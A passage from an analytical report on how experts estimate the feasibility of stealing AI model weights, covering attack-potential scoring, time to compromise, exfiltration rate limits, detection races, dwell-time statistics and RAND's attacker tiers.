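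Attack potential scores can also mix up total and marginal cost. The Common Criteria's elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the method and carrying out the attack, so an attacker who already has the method gets a score that is too high. Smart card evaluators avoid this by scoring identification (the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works) separately from exploitation (the effort of repeating it on another card). A presentation by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, shows that more than four months gets 6 points for identification but 10 for exploitation. The designers presumably care more about an attack that is quick to repeat, since it threatens every card. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, the vehicle standard doesn't make this distinction.

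The Common Criteria describe attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but none of the five factors in their table measures motivation. They leave it out because, except at the extremes, it is hard to infer from an attacker's motivation how probable an attack is. This keeps guesses about politics out of the score, but an attack that could start a war may get the same points as one that nobody would object to. RAND's scores include the attacker's willingness to act, so a developer can't convert one scale into the other by matching high effort with low feasibility.

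The points also omit the chance of success, just as a single price does. In the Common Criteria's worked example, users of a computer terminal choose a code of four to six digits. In the worst case for security, a user chooses four, and the system's rules leave 5,026 possible codes. An attacker can try 60 an hour, so the average search takes about 42 hours, which gives 1 point for time because it is more than a day. But an attacker who stops after 24 hours has tried 1,440 codes and has a 29% chance of success. An evaluator who considers that good enough, rather than requiring an even chance, would give 0 points. The choice is harmless here, but for a longer search it could change the time from six months to one.

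### Whether raters agree

The official example is also hard to reproduce. The Common Criteria give the attack a total of 1, for a layman with standard equipment, no special knowledge and "easy access", but their own table adds a point for easy access, which makes the total 2. They also describe the result as below Basic, although the table of ratings starts Basic at zero. "Easy access" may have meant unlimited access here, and neither point affects the conclusion that the code is weak. Still, if a simple official example leaves such questions open, evaluators will probably differ on complicated cases.

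*Automotive Hardware Attacks* reports that Greiner and colleagues found the ratings inconsistent and often unrealistic, and that analysts interpreted "window of opportunity" very differently. Kamtam and colleagues found that this factor doesn't distinguish remote attacks from physical ones, so they estimated it with a simulation instead of expert judgment.

The choice of scale can change a rating even when raters agree about the attack. Röttgermann and colleagues write that the vehicle standard's three recommended methods are unlikely to give the same ratings. They compared attack potential with another scale, HEAVENS, for all 256 combinations of expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment. The ratings matched in 189 cases, or 74%, and never differed by more than one level. But HEAVENS doesn't use elapsed time, so they calculated a value for elapsed time from the other four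 factors. The comparison tests only how well the two formulas agree when given the same inputs, and Röttgermann and colleagues expect different experts to choose different inputs.

People can agree much more when the questioner specifies the details. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a payment system for AI agents, eight people rated the severity of threats after two practice examples. The questionnaire specified the system's architecture for each threat, and participants rated the components of severity without choosing the final band. Their answers led to the same band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. The study measured severity rather than attack potential, and the reference ratings were one person's opinion, but the result suggests that a detailed form can keep people from picturing different scenarios.

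Averaging experts' answers is another remedy, though it can conceal the problem. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts ranked ten attacks by difficulty. Most considered one attack easy, but a single expert might have put it in any of the ten places. The averages of separate groups agreed closely, which is a good reason to ask several experts. But this agreement doesn't show that they all meant the same thing by "difficult", because two groups with the same mixture of meanings would also produce similar averages.

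### Why effort can be easier to judge than probability

Despite these weaknesses, questions about effort have the advantage that experts can draw on their own work to answer them. A professional who tests companies' defences may remember that her last three jobs took two, three and seven weeks, and which equipment she used. She can then adjust her answer for a better-protected target. She is much less likely to know what share of criminal gangs would have succeeded, since she has never seen most of their attempts.

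Other people can check parts of an expert's estimate of cost and effort. A supplier's catalogue shows what the equipment costs, a developer can count how many employees know a secret, and a test team can try the attack and record the hours. To check an estimate that a single operation has a 30% chance of success, someone would have to repeat the operation many times.

Scoring effort also makes disagreements easier to trace. Suppose one expert gives an attack 14 points and another gives it 21. When they compare their scores for each factor, they may find that they differ only over the design documents, which one considers public and the other sensitive. The developer can settle that by checking who has access to the documents. If the experts had instead given probabilities of 40% and 15%, they would have had to reconstruct their reasoning to find out where they disagreed.

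## Time to compromise: feasible by when

If an expert says a break-in would take her team seven weeks, a developer still can't tell whether a gang could steal the weights by the end of the year. She may have counted only the weeks after her team first got into the network, and she may have had a typical job in mind or a lucky one. To use her estimate, the developer needs to know when it starts and ends, what counts toward it, and how likely the attacker is to finish in that time.

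### Start, end and clock

Time to compromise is how long an attacker needs to get from a stated start to a stated goal. Suppose a gang begins planning on day 0. It sends its first deceptive email on day 90, controls an employee's account on day 100, and has a complete copy of the weights on day 200.

| The clock starts at | Time to the first foothold | Time to a complete copy |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (day 0) | 100 days | 200 days |
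| First contact (day 90) | 10 days | 110 days |
| First foothold (day 100) | none | 100 days |

Experts who agree on every date could therefore give any answer from 10 to 200 days.

Some published figures for time to compromise are measured from a late start to an early end point in the attack. Dark Reading's *Attacker Dwell Time Still Too Long, Research Shows* quotes a Verizon report on data breaches in which 87% of compromises took minutes or less. Verizon measured from the attacker's first action to the first compromise of any asset, and said it couldn't determine how long attackers had spent preparing. The figure also covers only successful breaches, so it leaves out attackers who tried for months and gave up.

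*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, 2005) also uses an early endpoint, defining time to compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain some level of privilege on one component of a system. For a thief who wants model weights, that may be only the first of several steps.

Time to compromise can be measured in calendar time or person-hours. McQueen and colleagues had to interpret a figure from an earlier experiment, in which teams of two amateurs took about four hours on average to break in. The four hours could have been the team's combined time or the time each member spent, which would make the total eight person-hours. They "somewhat arbitrarily" chose eight.

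The difference between person-hours and calendar time matters more for large teams. A hundred people working for a year put in about as many hours as a thousand people working for five weeks, but the thousand might not finish in five weeks. Some parts of an operation are mostly waiting, such as waiting for a human agent to get through a hiring process. Person-hours are useful for estimating cost, but a deadline has to be measured in calendar time, which could also shrink if AI agents do the work around the clock.

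### One belief, three deadlines

Even with the start, end and clock fixed, the same attack can take a month or three years depending on luck, so an expert's belief about how long it will take is a probability distribution. A questioner can ask for the chance of success by a given date, or for quantiles, such as the dates by which success has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

A single "typical" time doesn't show how early some attempts could succeed. An expert whose median is one year thinks half of all attempts would succeed sooner than that. Experts also need to be able to answer "never". If an expert thinks 30% of attempts would fail however long they went on, she can't give a date by which success has a 90% chance, and an average time would have to leave those attempts out.

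The simplest distribution assumes a constant rate, which means that an attacker who hasn't succeeded yet always has the same chance of succeeding tomorrow. If λ is the rate per year and *t* is the time in years, then

P(success by time *t*) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

A 50% chance of success within a year makes λ about 0.69, which means the chance that the attacker has not yet succeeded halves every year. After two months that chance is 0.5^(1/6), or 89%, so the chance of success is 11%. After four years it is 0.5⁴, or 6%, so the chance of success is 94%. The same belief therefore corresponds to a 1, 3 or 5 on RAND's scale, depending on whether the deadline is two months, one year or four years.

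A constant rate also implies that an attacker who has been trying for eleven months is no closer to success than on the first day. Few people who have planned a long project would believe that. Here are three experts who agree that the chance within a year is 50%:

| What the expert believes | Two months | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success takes one step, at a constant rate | 11% | 50% | 94% |
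| Success takes three steps in a row, each at the same constant rate | 1% | 50% | over 99% |
| There is a 50% chance that a usable flaw exists, and the attacker finds it within weeks if it does | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A developer that knows only the one-year figure can't tell whether its chance of losing the weights in the next two months is 1% or 50%.

RAND's scores already include deadlines, but these differ by tier. A 5 for OC5 means that the attack is likely to succeed in an operation that may last years, so it doesn't imply that the state could do it within a few months.

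### Does the rate stay constant?

In the 1990s, Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden collected data on this by letting people attack real systems. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes an experiment in which they invited undergraduate students to attack a distributed computer system and recorded their activity continuously. From this and similar experiments they formed a hypothesis that an attack has three phases:

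- In the learning phase, attackers are finding their way around and rarely succeed.
- In the standard attack phase, they succeed much more often.
- In the innovative attack phase, success becomes unlikely again, presumably because the known methods have run out and they have to invent new ones.

*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) reports that the times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, which is what a constant breach rate produces. The experiments therefore support a constant rate only for this middle phase. Applying that rate from the first day would overestimate the chance of an early success. The rate would also be too high for a target that nobody can break into by standard methods, and a well-defended AI developer may be such a target.

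The students' aim also differed from a thief's. The experiment measured the time between successive breaches of any kind, but someone stealing weights needs particular breaches in a particular order, which is closer to the second row of the table above.

McQueen and colleagues built a change of pace into their model, which they designed for industrial control systems. The time depends on which of three situations the attacker is in:

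- The attacker has a ready-made exploit for a known flaw. This takes one day on average.
- There is a known flaw, but the attacker has no exploit for it. This takes 5.8 days for each flaw the attacker tries, which was then the average time between the announcement of a flaw and the release of an exploit.
- The attacker has to find a new flaw or wait for one. This takes an expert 21 days on average and a novice 193.

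Only the third situation uses a constant rate. The chance of being in the first is 1 − e^(−*vm*/*k*), where *v* is the number of known flaws in the component, *m* is the number of exploits the attacker has, and *k* is the total number of known flaws, which the model sets at 9,447. McQueen and colleagues give an expert 450 exploits, so against a component with 19 known flaws, the expert has a 60% chance of having a suitable one. The expert needs 1 day with a suitable exploit and 5.8 days without one, so the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or 2.9 days.

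The component in this example was the weakest part of a real control system. Security improvements had reduced its known flaws from 19 to 11, which in the model raises the expert's time only from 2.9 days to 3.8. Removing the last 11 would raise it to 21 days. If the model is roughly right, fixing only some of the known flaws delays a skilled attacker very little.

McQueen and colleagues say they haven't validated these estimates. One step in the calculation also doesn't fit the constant rate. The model assumes that a new flaw appears every 30 days on average, then subtracts half this gap because the attacker typically arrives in the middle of it. That would be correct if flaws appeared at regular intervals. Under a constant rate, the average wait is the full 30 days no matter when the attacker arrives, which would make the expert's figure 36 days instead of 21.

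The largest test of the constant-rate assumption is Hannes Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), which analysed real intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. Holm, who also worked on the Stockholm surveys of success rates, found that other distributions fitted the data significantly better than a constant rate did. The time to a computer's first intrusion was closest to a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of computers that go without an intrusion for a very long time. Later intrusions on the same computer tended to come faster than earlier ones.

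The long tail may exist because some computers are more at risk than others. Suppose half of them have a 50% chance of infection each month, and the other half have a 50% chance every five years. Each computer's risk is constant, but the group's infection rate falls over time. About 56% of the computers are infected in the first year, and only 13% of the remaining ones in the second, because nearly all the high-risk computers are already infected. Similarly, an expert who isn't sure which kind of company she is rating should give a lower chance of compromise for the second year than for the first, assuming nothing happened in the first.

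Holm's data come mostly from everyday infections of ordinary computers and include only detected intrusions, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for a spy agency that wants one particular file. But they weaken the case for assuming a constant rate by default. That assumption is reasonable for converting a one-year estimate into an eighteen-month one. For converting a one-year estimate into a two-month one, it could overestimate the probability of theft by a factor of ten or underestimate it by a factor of five, as the three experts show, so it is better to ask about both deadlines.

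### The two-month window in AI 2027

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) includes a time limit in its definition of security. It is a supplement to AI 2027, a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. The supplement adapts RAND's five levels into "weights security levels". A developer is at level 4, for example, if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an OC4 attempt to steal its best model's weights in under two months.

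This is more precise than RAND's own definition of SL4, a system that can "likely thwart most" OC4 operations, because it specifies a probability, a deadline, an attacker and a goal. Its 5% limit is also much stricter than RAND's 20% cut-off for calling an attack feasible.

But the 5% applies to two months, and a year contains six such periods. If a state makes a new attempt in each of them and the attempts are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.95⁶, or 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of theft within the year. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the developer would need to withstand each attempt with a probability of more than 99%. (If the attempts all depend on the same flaw, the yearly chance could stay close to 5%.)

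The same arithmetic applies to a poll that Dean cites. At a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would "most likely" steal a leading model's weights from a US company before 2030. Dean takes this as a sign that current security is far from stopping states. That may be true, but the poll isn't enough to establish it. There were about 30 two-month periods between the workshop and 2030. If a single company met the 95% standard in each period, against a new attempt each time, it would still have a 79% chance of losing its weights. A participant could therefore agree with the statement and also believe that companies already met Dean's standard against states.

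Dean adds such details to make the levels relevant to the scenario, by tying them to how quickly a thief would have to move the file. He doesn't explain why he chose two months rather than one or six, but the scenario suggests a reason for a short window. In it, AI systems speed up AI research 25-fold by August 2027, so two months bring as much progress as four years would at the normal pace. A thief who took a year would end up with an obsolete model.

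There are several problems with the window, even for someone who accepts the scenario:

- RAND's OC4 operations last a year and its OC5 operations last several. If the two months cover the whole operation, the attackers don't get the time that defines their tier. If they cover only the final theft, an attacker can prepare for ten months first, which makes the standard much harder to meet. The definition fits both readings.
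- The window doesn't stay the same length in terms of progress. The scenario's speed-up reaches 1,000-fold by December 2027, and by then even a theft that took two months would be far too slow to matter commercially.
- Dean's own figures match it only for 2027. For April 2027 he gives a file of 10 terabytes and a required transfer rate of 5 terabytes a month, which takes two months. For December 2025 he gives 4 terabytes and 1 terabyte a month, which takes four.

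The case for two months is weaker outside the scenario. If AI progress is slower, a stolen model stays useful for longer, so attackers can take longer to steal it. A developer would then learn more from asking about one year.

### How fast the file can leave

Getting in can take a lucky attacker minutes, but copying the file can't be quicker than the connection allows. The shortest possible transfer time is

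transfer time = file size ÷ permitted outward data rate.

For a 10-terabyte file, it works out as follows:

| Permitted outward rate | Shortest time for a full copy |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 22 hours |
| 15 megabits per second (about 5 terabytes a month) | two months |
| 1 megabit per second | two and a half years |
| 5% of the file's size per year | 20 years |

A thief could finish in Dean's two months at a transfer rate slower than many home internet connections. To rule out a two-month theft by this route, a data centre would have to keep its outgoing traffic below that rate. Dean considers restricting high-bandwidth connections out of data centres the main challenge in reaching level 3.

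RAND includes "hardware-enforced limits on output rate" among its measures for SL4. Hardware enforcement matters because an intruder who takes over the software could switch off a software limit. If the hardware let out no more than 5% of the file's size in a year, as in the last row, a year-long OC4 operation would get at most 5% of the file.

This limit changes the shape of an expert's distribution. If attacks succeed at a constant rate, there is always some chance of success by tomorrow, but with a transfer limit that works, the chance of a complete copy by that route is zero until the transfer time has passed, however skilled the attacker is. The attacker also needs time to get in. The transfer time depends on the size of the file. Dean expects the leading model to shrink from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 in December, which would halve the transfer time at the same data rate. A developer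 could then fall below its security level without changing its defences.

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The model's answers to customers complicate such limits because they are also outgoing data. A service that produced 100 billion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, would send out 400 gigabytes a day. If the limit were 5% of a 10-terabyte file per year, or 500 gigabytes, the service would reach it on the second day. A model that only the developer's own researchers use could operate under a much tighter limit.

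The 20 years also apply to only one route. A limit on the connection doesn't slow down a thief who:

- finds another copy of the weights on a less protected system;
- collects different parts of the file from several sites, each with its own limit (four sites would reduce 20 years to five);
- carries off the drives or machines that hold the weights;
- gets the limit itself removed, for instance through the company that supplied the hardware;
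- trains an imitation on the model's answers, which may take far less data than the file contains.

Even an expert who thinks the limit is sound should therefore not answer "20 years" when asked about theft in general. If she gives these other routes a combined 15% chance of success within a year, her answer for the year is 15%. The developer has more opportunities to notice a thief who must stay connected longer, but the risk of detection is a separate question from how long the transfer takes.

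### Answers expire

A theft four years from now may be nearly certain and still not worth much money to prevent, because better models will have replaced the stolen one. Suppose a model is worth $200 million today and loses half its value every six months. It would be worth $159 million if stolen after two months, $50 million after a year, and less than $1 million after four years.

Combining an expert's distribution with this decline in value gives the average loss from theft. If the chance of theft is 50% in the first year and the rate is constant, the thief will almost certainly succeed eventually, but the average loss is only a third of the original value, or $67 million. A defence that extends the time needed for an even chance of theft from one year to two reduces the average loss to $40 million. It is therefore worth up to $27 million to the developer, even though it doesn't make theft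 impossible.

The dangers of a stolen model may not fade the same way. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after its maker has released better ones. Anyone who asks how long the weights need to stay secret therefore has to specify whether the concern is lost sales or misuse.

An expert's answer also goes out of date. RAND's scores, for instance, are for 2024. That year, RAND said that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip is working on it, was not yet ready for production and that SL5 was not possible at the time. Either could change, which would change the scores for some attacks.

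Attacks don't always get harder, however. McQueen and colleagues point out that the time to compromise a component falls as people discover new flaws, unless its owner keeps installing fixes, which owners are often slow to do. RAND gives the example of SamSam, a program that criminals used between 2015 and 2018 to lock victims' files for ransom. It relied on flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. An expert who said in 2012 that software makers' fixes would soon stop those attacks from working would have been wrong, because the victims didn't install the fixes.

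A question with a distant deadline makes the expert forecast how the company's defences will change. Dean expects the leading US company to be at level 2 in December 2025, level 3 in December 2026, level 4 in August 2027 and level 5 by December 2027. Two experts who agree with this forecast could still differ by several points on RAND's scale when asked in 2025 whether an OC4 attacker could steal the weights "by the end of 2027", because one might picture the defences of 2025 and the other those of late 2027. The question should state a date for the defences as well as a deadline for the theft.

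Developers have a similar problem when they use old scores to plan new defences. RAND warns that some measures in its highest level may take years to put in place. A company that began a three-year project in 2026 based on the 2024 scores would finish in 2029, and would then have to stop that year's attackers with defences designed around five-year-old opinions.

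## Chance of detection: whether a theft that is noticed still counts

The longer a theft takes, the more chances the developer has to notice it, so an expert may lower her estimate of feasibility to allow for detection. But "detection" can refer to four different events:

| Event | Does the thief get the weights? | What it can cost the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices in time to stop the copy | No | The operation, and any tools it exposed |
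| The developer notices after the copy has left | Yes | The tools, and its access to the network |
| Someone identifies the attacker | Makes no difference | Arrests, sanctions or retaliation |
| The public learns of the operation | Makes no difference | Embarrassment, and more pressure on governments to respond |

Only detection in time prevents the loss, because the developer can't disable a stolen copy.

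A developer may learn of a theft from someone else. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers attacks that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence on their own in 52% of cases. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%.

Late detection, attribution and disclosure still affect whether an attacker attempts a theft. Late detection can stop the attacker from reusing a tool as planned, and Ladish (2024) says in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that replacing a zero-day costs millions of dollars.

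Attribution adds the risk of punishment. Suppose a state expects to gain $300 million from an operation and to lose $1 billion through sanctions if investigators trace it. With a 20% chance of attribution, the expected loss is $200 million and the operation is worthwhile. With a 40% chance, the expected loss is $400 million and the state doesn't attempt it, even though the developer is no better at stopping the weights from being copied. On RAND's scale, this change counts toward the attacker's willingness, while detection in time to stop the copying counts toward the chance that the attack works.

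### A race between theft and detection

One can treat a theft as a race between the attacker's success and the developer's detection. Let λ be the monthly rate at which the attacker succeeds and μ the monthly rate at which the developer detects the operation. If both rates are constant and detection ends the operation, then

P(success by month *t*) = λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)*t*)).

The part in brackets is the chance that the race is over by month *t*, and the fraction is the chance that the attacker won it. With a success rate of 0.1 and a detection rate of 0.3, the attacker eventually wins 0.1/0.4, or 25% of the time. The chance by a given deadline is lower:

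| Deadline | If detection ends the operation | If nobody detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 10% |
| 3 months | 17% | 26% |
| 6 months | 23% | 45% |
| 12 months | 25% | 70% |
| None | 25% | 100% |

Two experts could agree on both rates and still give answers about a factor of two apart. One takes "feasible within six months" to mean that the attacker finishes before anyone stops it, and says 23%. The other considers only whether the attacker has the skill and time, and says 45%. These answers would score 2 and 3 on RAND's scale. With a three-month deadline, the experts' answers would fall on opposite sides of RAND's 20% cut-off.

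Whether detection counts matters more when the deadline is longer. An undetected attacker keeps benefiting from extra time, but when detection is possible, there is a 91% chance that the attacker will either steal the weights or be detected within six months. Experts who seem to disagree about how much extra time helps an attacker may therefore disagree only about whether to count detection.

These results depend on both assumptions. Detection doesn't always end an operation, for instance. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, mention a break-in at the telecoms company Nortel that began in 2000. According to the public database they analysed, discovery took four years and containment took ten. In the example above, the eventual chance of theft rises from 25% to 32% if the developer needs a month to remove an intruder it has noticed and the intruder keeps working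 at the same rate in the meantime. It rises to 40% if half of all detections fail to remove the intruder at all.

The result also depends on assuming a constant success rate. At a rate of 0.1 a month, a theft takes ten months on average, but a lucky attacker may finish in the first week. If the theft instead takes exactly ten months, the attacker has to stay unnoticed the whole time and has only a 5% chance of success.

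Attackers can also choose how much risk to take. Suppose a more cautious attacker works half as fast, at 0.05 a month, and cuts the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.05 by doing so. Its chance of success within six months is still 23%, but its eventual chance doubles to 50%. If an expert answers only the six-month question, readers can't tell which kind of attacker she has in mind.

### Protection must outlast detection and response

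Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, gave this kind of race a name. The rule of time-based security is that a system is secure if

P > D + R,

where P is how long the protection holds, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is how long it takes to respond.

In a later article, Schwartau applies the rule to a jewellery shop. The window gives no protection, the alarm goes off within a second, and the thieves assume the police need two minutes. They therefore have 121 seconds, and the owner has to ask how much they can carry away in that time. Schwartau's example for a computer network allows ten seconds to detect the intruder, two minutes to alert someone, five minutes for that person to reach a computer and two minutes to fix the problem. This leaves the intruder with nine minutes and ten seconds.

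An AI developer can calculate how much of its model a thief could copy in that time. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy about 69 gigabytes in 9 minutes and 10 seconds, which is less than 1% of a 10-terabyte file. But Schwartau notes that notifying the right person can take as long as 64 hours, which is enough time to copy the whole file almost three times.

A slow response can make early detection useless. Farhang and Grossklags give the example of an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in February 2014 and told ground control that he had done so, which made detection almost immediate. The Swiss Air Force didn't start work until eight in the morning, so the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 without an escort from it.

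Schwartau recommends assuming that P, the time a computer network's defences will hold, is zero, because nobody can measure it. A working limit on the rate of outgoing data is a partial exception, since it sets a minimum time for copying the weights. The developer can compare this time with how long it has taken to detect and remove intruders in tests.

The rule treats each duration as a fixed number, but detection may take an hour in one case and a year in another. If the detection rate is constant and copying takes as long as the median time to detection, the thief has a 50% chance of finishing unnoticed. To reduce that chance to 5%, copying must take about 4.3 times the median, plus the time needed to respond.

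### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Security companies publish figures for dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects them. Mandiant reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The 2025 figure covers the targeted attacks that its consultants investigated that year.

Spies stay much longer than the typical intruder. The median stay was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Stays averaged 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access.

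The choice among these figures makes a large difference to the race. Here is the eventual chance of theft for an attacker with a success rate of 0.1 a month, if each figure reflects a constant detection rate:

| Dwell time | Detection rate per month | Chance of theft | Score on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median, all cases) | 1.5 | 6% | 1 |
| 122 days (median, espionage) | 0.17 | 37% | 2 |
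| 393 days (average, BRICKSTORM) | 0.08 | 56% | 3 |

Experts would therefore call the theft infeasible if they used the headline figure for a spy agency, but feasible if they used the espionage figure.

Average discovery times also can't be compared directly with medians. Farhang and Grossklags found an average of 198 days in 150 hacking and malware incidents from the years up to 2016, but about 72% of the discoveries took less time than that, because a few very long cases raised the average. The difference between 198 days and Mandiant's median of 14 therefore doesn't show how much detection has improved.

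The same database has some evidence on who wins the race. Of 1,795 incidents, only five had an exact figure for how long it took before data left the network, and four of these also had an exact discovery time. The data left first in all four:

| Time until data left | Time until discovery |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 15 days |
| 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 weeks | 1 month |
| 2 months | 1 year |

Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate. The database also records when the first data left, and someone stealing terabytes would need more time after that.

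### Why dwell times mislead

Dwell-time statistics cover only intrusions that somebody found. Suppose ten spies break into similar networks. The victims find five of them, after 5, 10, 14, 30 and 120 days, and never find the other five. The published median would be 14 days, even though the victims find only three of the ten spies within 14 days and take 120 days to find half.

Better detection can even make the median look worse. If one of the victims improves its monitoring and finds a sixth spy after 900 days, the median rises from 14 days to 22. Something similar may have happened in Mandiant's data. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, but it's unclear from the figures whether spies were more active or investigators were better at finding them.

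Other features of the data also affect the figures:

- Some attackers want the victim to know. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, the attackers told the victim 44% of the time. The dwell time then shows when the criminals were ready to be paid. A spy who wants to keep a stolen model secret would never send such a message.
- Investigators may not be able to tell when an intrusion began. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, warns that many organisations delete their activity records after 90 days, which leaves them unable to see how an intruder who arrived a year ago got in. If investigators date the start from the oldest surviving record, the dwell time will be too short.
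- A company that catches an intruder within minutes may never need to hire Mandiant. The sample may therefore leave out some very short intrusions as well as the ones that nobody found.

Missing cases that were detected quickly could make detection look slower than it is, so the bias could run in either direction. For weight theft by a spy agency, though, the missing cases that took a long time to detect probably matter more, because spy agencies try to stay hidden.

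It is hard to say how many cases are missing. Ladish argues that most state attacks are never detected, because most entries on leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency don't appear in public reports. But some of those targets may have found the intruders and kept quiet, and the agency may never have got into others. The comparison shows that disclosure is rare, but it doesn't establish how often attacks are detected.

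### Attackers that don't need to hide

An attacker's chance of success also depends on which of the four events it can accept. RAND says that an armed break-in may or may not be covert, and that it is easier to trace once detected because the people who carry it out need a lot of training and resources. Suppose a state's team has a 75% chance of getting away with a complete copy and, if it succeeds, a 40% chance that nobody identifies the state and a 5% chance that nobody notices the theft.

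| What the state insists on | Chance of an acceptable result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | 75% | 4 |
| Getting them without anyone identifying it | 30% | 2 |
| Getting them without anyone noticing | 4% | 1 |

Three experts could agree on all these probabilities and still give scores of 4, 2 and 1. The attack is the same in each row, so stronger measures to prevent theft would address only part of the difference between the scores.

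Some physical attacks expose the attacker less. RAND writes that if a building is easy to enter, a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals and run almost no risk itself. An expert may therefore think that even a cautious state would try if they picture hired burglars, but not if they picture the state's own soldiers.

For hacking, accepting detection can make a theft either more or less likely to succeed. Suppose a patient thief copies a 10-terabyte file over two months to avoid attention, while a hasty one copies it at 1 gigabit per second and sets off an alarm immediately. If the detection rate for the patient thief is 0.3 a month, that thief has a 55% chance of finishing unnoticed. The hasty thief needs 22 hours, so the theft fails if the developer responds in nine minutes and succeeds if the response takes 64 hours. Experts who disagree about hasty attackers may therefore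 disagree about how quickly the developer would respond, for example whether anyone is on duty at the weekend.

RAND's usual assumption that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret leaves out at least three situations:

- **Open seizure by a foreign state.** During a war, a government may no longer care whether anyone identifies it, and may have less to lose from the retaliation that RAND expects a military takeover to provoke.
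- **Seizure by the developer's own government.** On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, according to RAND, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. The victims noticed at once, but had nobody to call. In Schwartau's terms, D was almost zero and R had no limit.
- **Secrecy that matters only for a while.** A state may need to stay hidden until it has the file and not mind if the developer finds out the next day. Such an attacker can use tools that it expects to lose, and can delete records or damage systems on its way out.

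The assumption that attackers want to avoid detection is reasonable for ordinary espionage and gives experts a common picture of the attacker. But a low feasibility score based on that assumption may no longer apply if relations between two governments break down.

### What RAND's experts had to decide for themselves

RAND's 2024 study didn't define the chance of detection as a separate quantity for its experts to estimate. None of the published interview questions mentions detection, though the interviews were informal and some experts may have raised it. Readers can't tell from the published scores whether, or by how much, the chance of detection lowered them.

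This is harder to work out because RAND counts steps towards the weights as successes, and some steps help the attacker only temporarily. Suppose a criminal steals an engineer's password at night and the developer cancels it in the morning. One expert might count the attack as a success because the criminal obtained a useful password, while another might count it only if the criminal had time to use it. Experts couldn't disagree in this way about a complete copy of the weights.

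Participants in the 2026 study rated both attacks and defences. An expert who thinks that monitoring would catch an intruder could lower the attack's rating, raise the rating for monitoring, or do both. If she did both, the gap scores that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues calculated would count the same detection twice, and the defences would look stronger than she believes they are.

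## Which attacker the expert has in mind

Whether a thief needs to stay hidden depends on who the thief is, and so do its skill, money and access. RAND intended its five tiers to give every expert the same attacker to rate. Besides people, time and money, the tiers specify what the attacker already has when the operation starts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced these definitions in 2026:

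| Tier | People and skill | Time | Budget up to | Infrastructure at the start | Access to the developer at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal | None |
| OC3, outsiders | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major | None |
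| OC3, insiders | Much less expertise than the outsiders | Not specified | Much less than the outsiders | Not specified | Significant, for example as a senior researcher |
| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast, plus state powers such as intercepting communications | Not specified |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level, plus the same state powers | Developed over decades, but it is unclear to what |

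This is far more detail than "a criminal gang" or "a state", but two experts can still read the same row and picture different attackers.

### What the definitions leave open

Each definition begins "Operations roughly less capable than or comparable to", followed by the people, time and money in the table. This sets an upper limit for the tier but doesn't describe a typical operation in it. RAND adds that each tier includes the capacities of all the tiers below it, so the only lower limit is the upper limit of the previous tier. An operation with 150 people and $20 million is too big for OC4, so it falls in OC5 with operations that cost 50 times as much. An expert who pictures the smaller operation might give an attack a 35% chance, for a score of 2, and one who pictures the $1 billion operation might give it 85%, for a score of 5.

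Real states are spread across this range. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, apparently per year. A single operation at the OC5 ceiling would use up that budget for 15 months to two and a half years. The US Department of Defense had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. An expert who has North Korea in mind as a top state attacker is therefore assuming a much smaller budget than one who has the United States in mind.

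It is also unclear whether the budget includes salaries. OC4's $10 million for 100 people comes to $100,000 each for a year's work. If the average employee costs $80,000, only $2 million is left for everything else. If the state pays its staff from another budget, the operation has the full $10 million, enough to buy an iPhone exploit at the $5 million to $7 million one broker offered in 2024. RAND's phrase "total budget" suggests that salaries count, but "on the specific operation" suggests that only additional spending counts, which would exclude the salaries of staff the agency would employ anyway. Counting wages makes little sense for OC1, because several days of a professional's time could easily cost more than its $1,000 budget.

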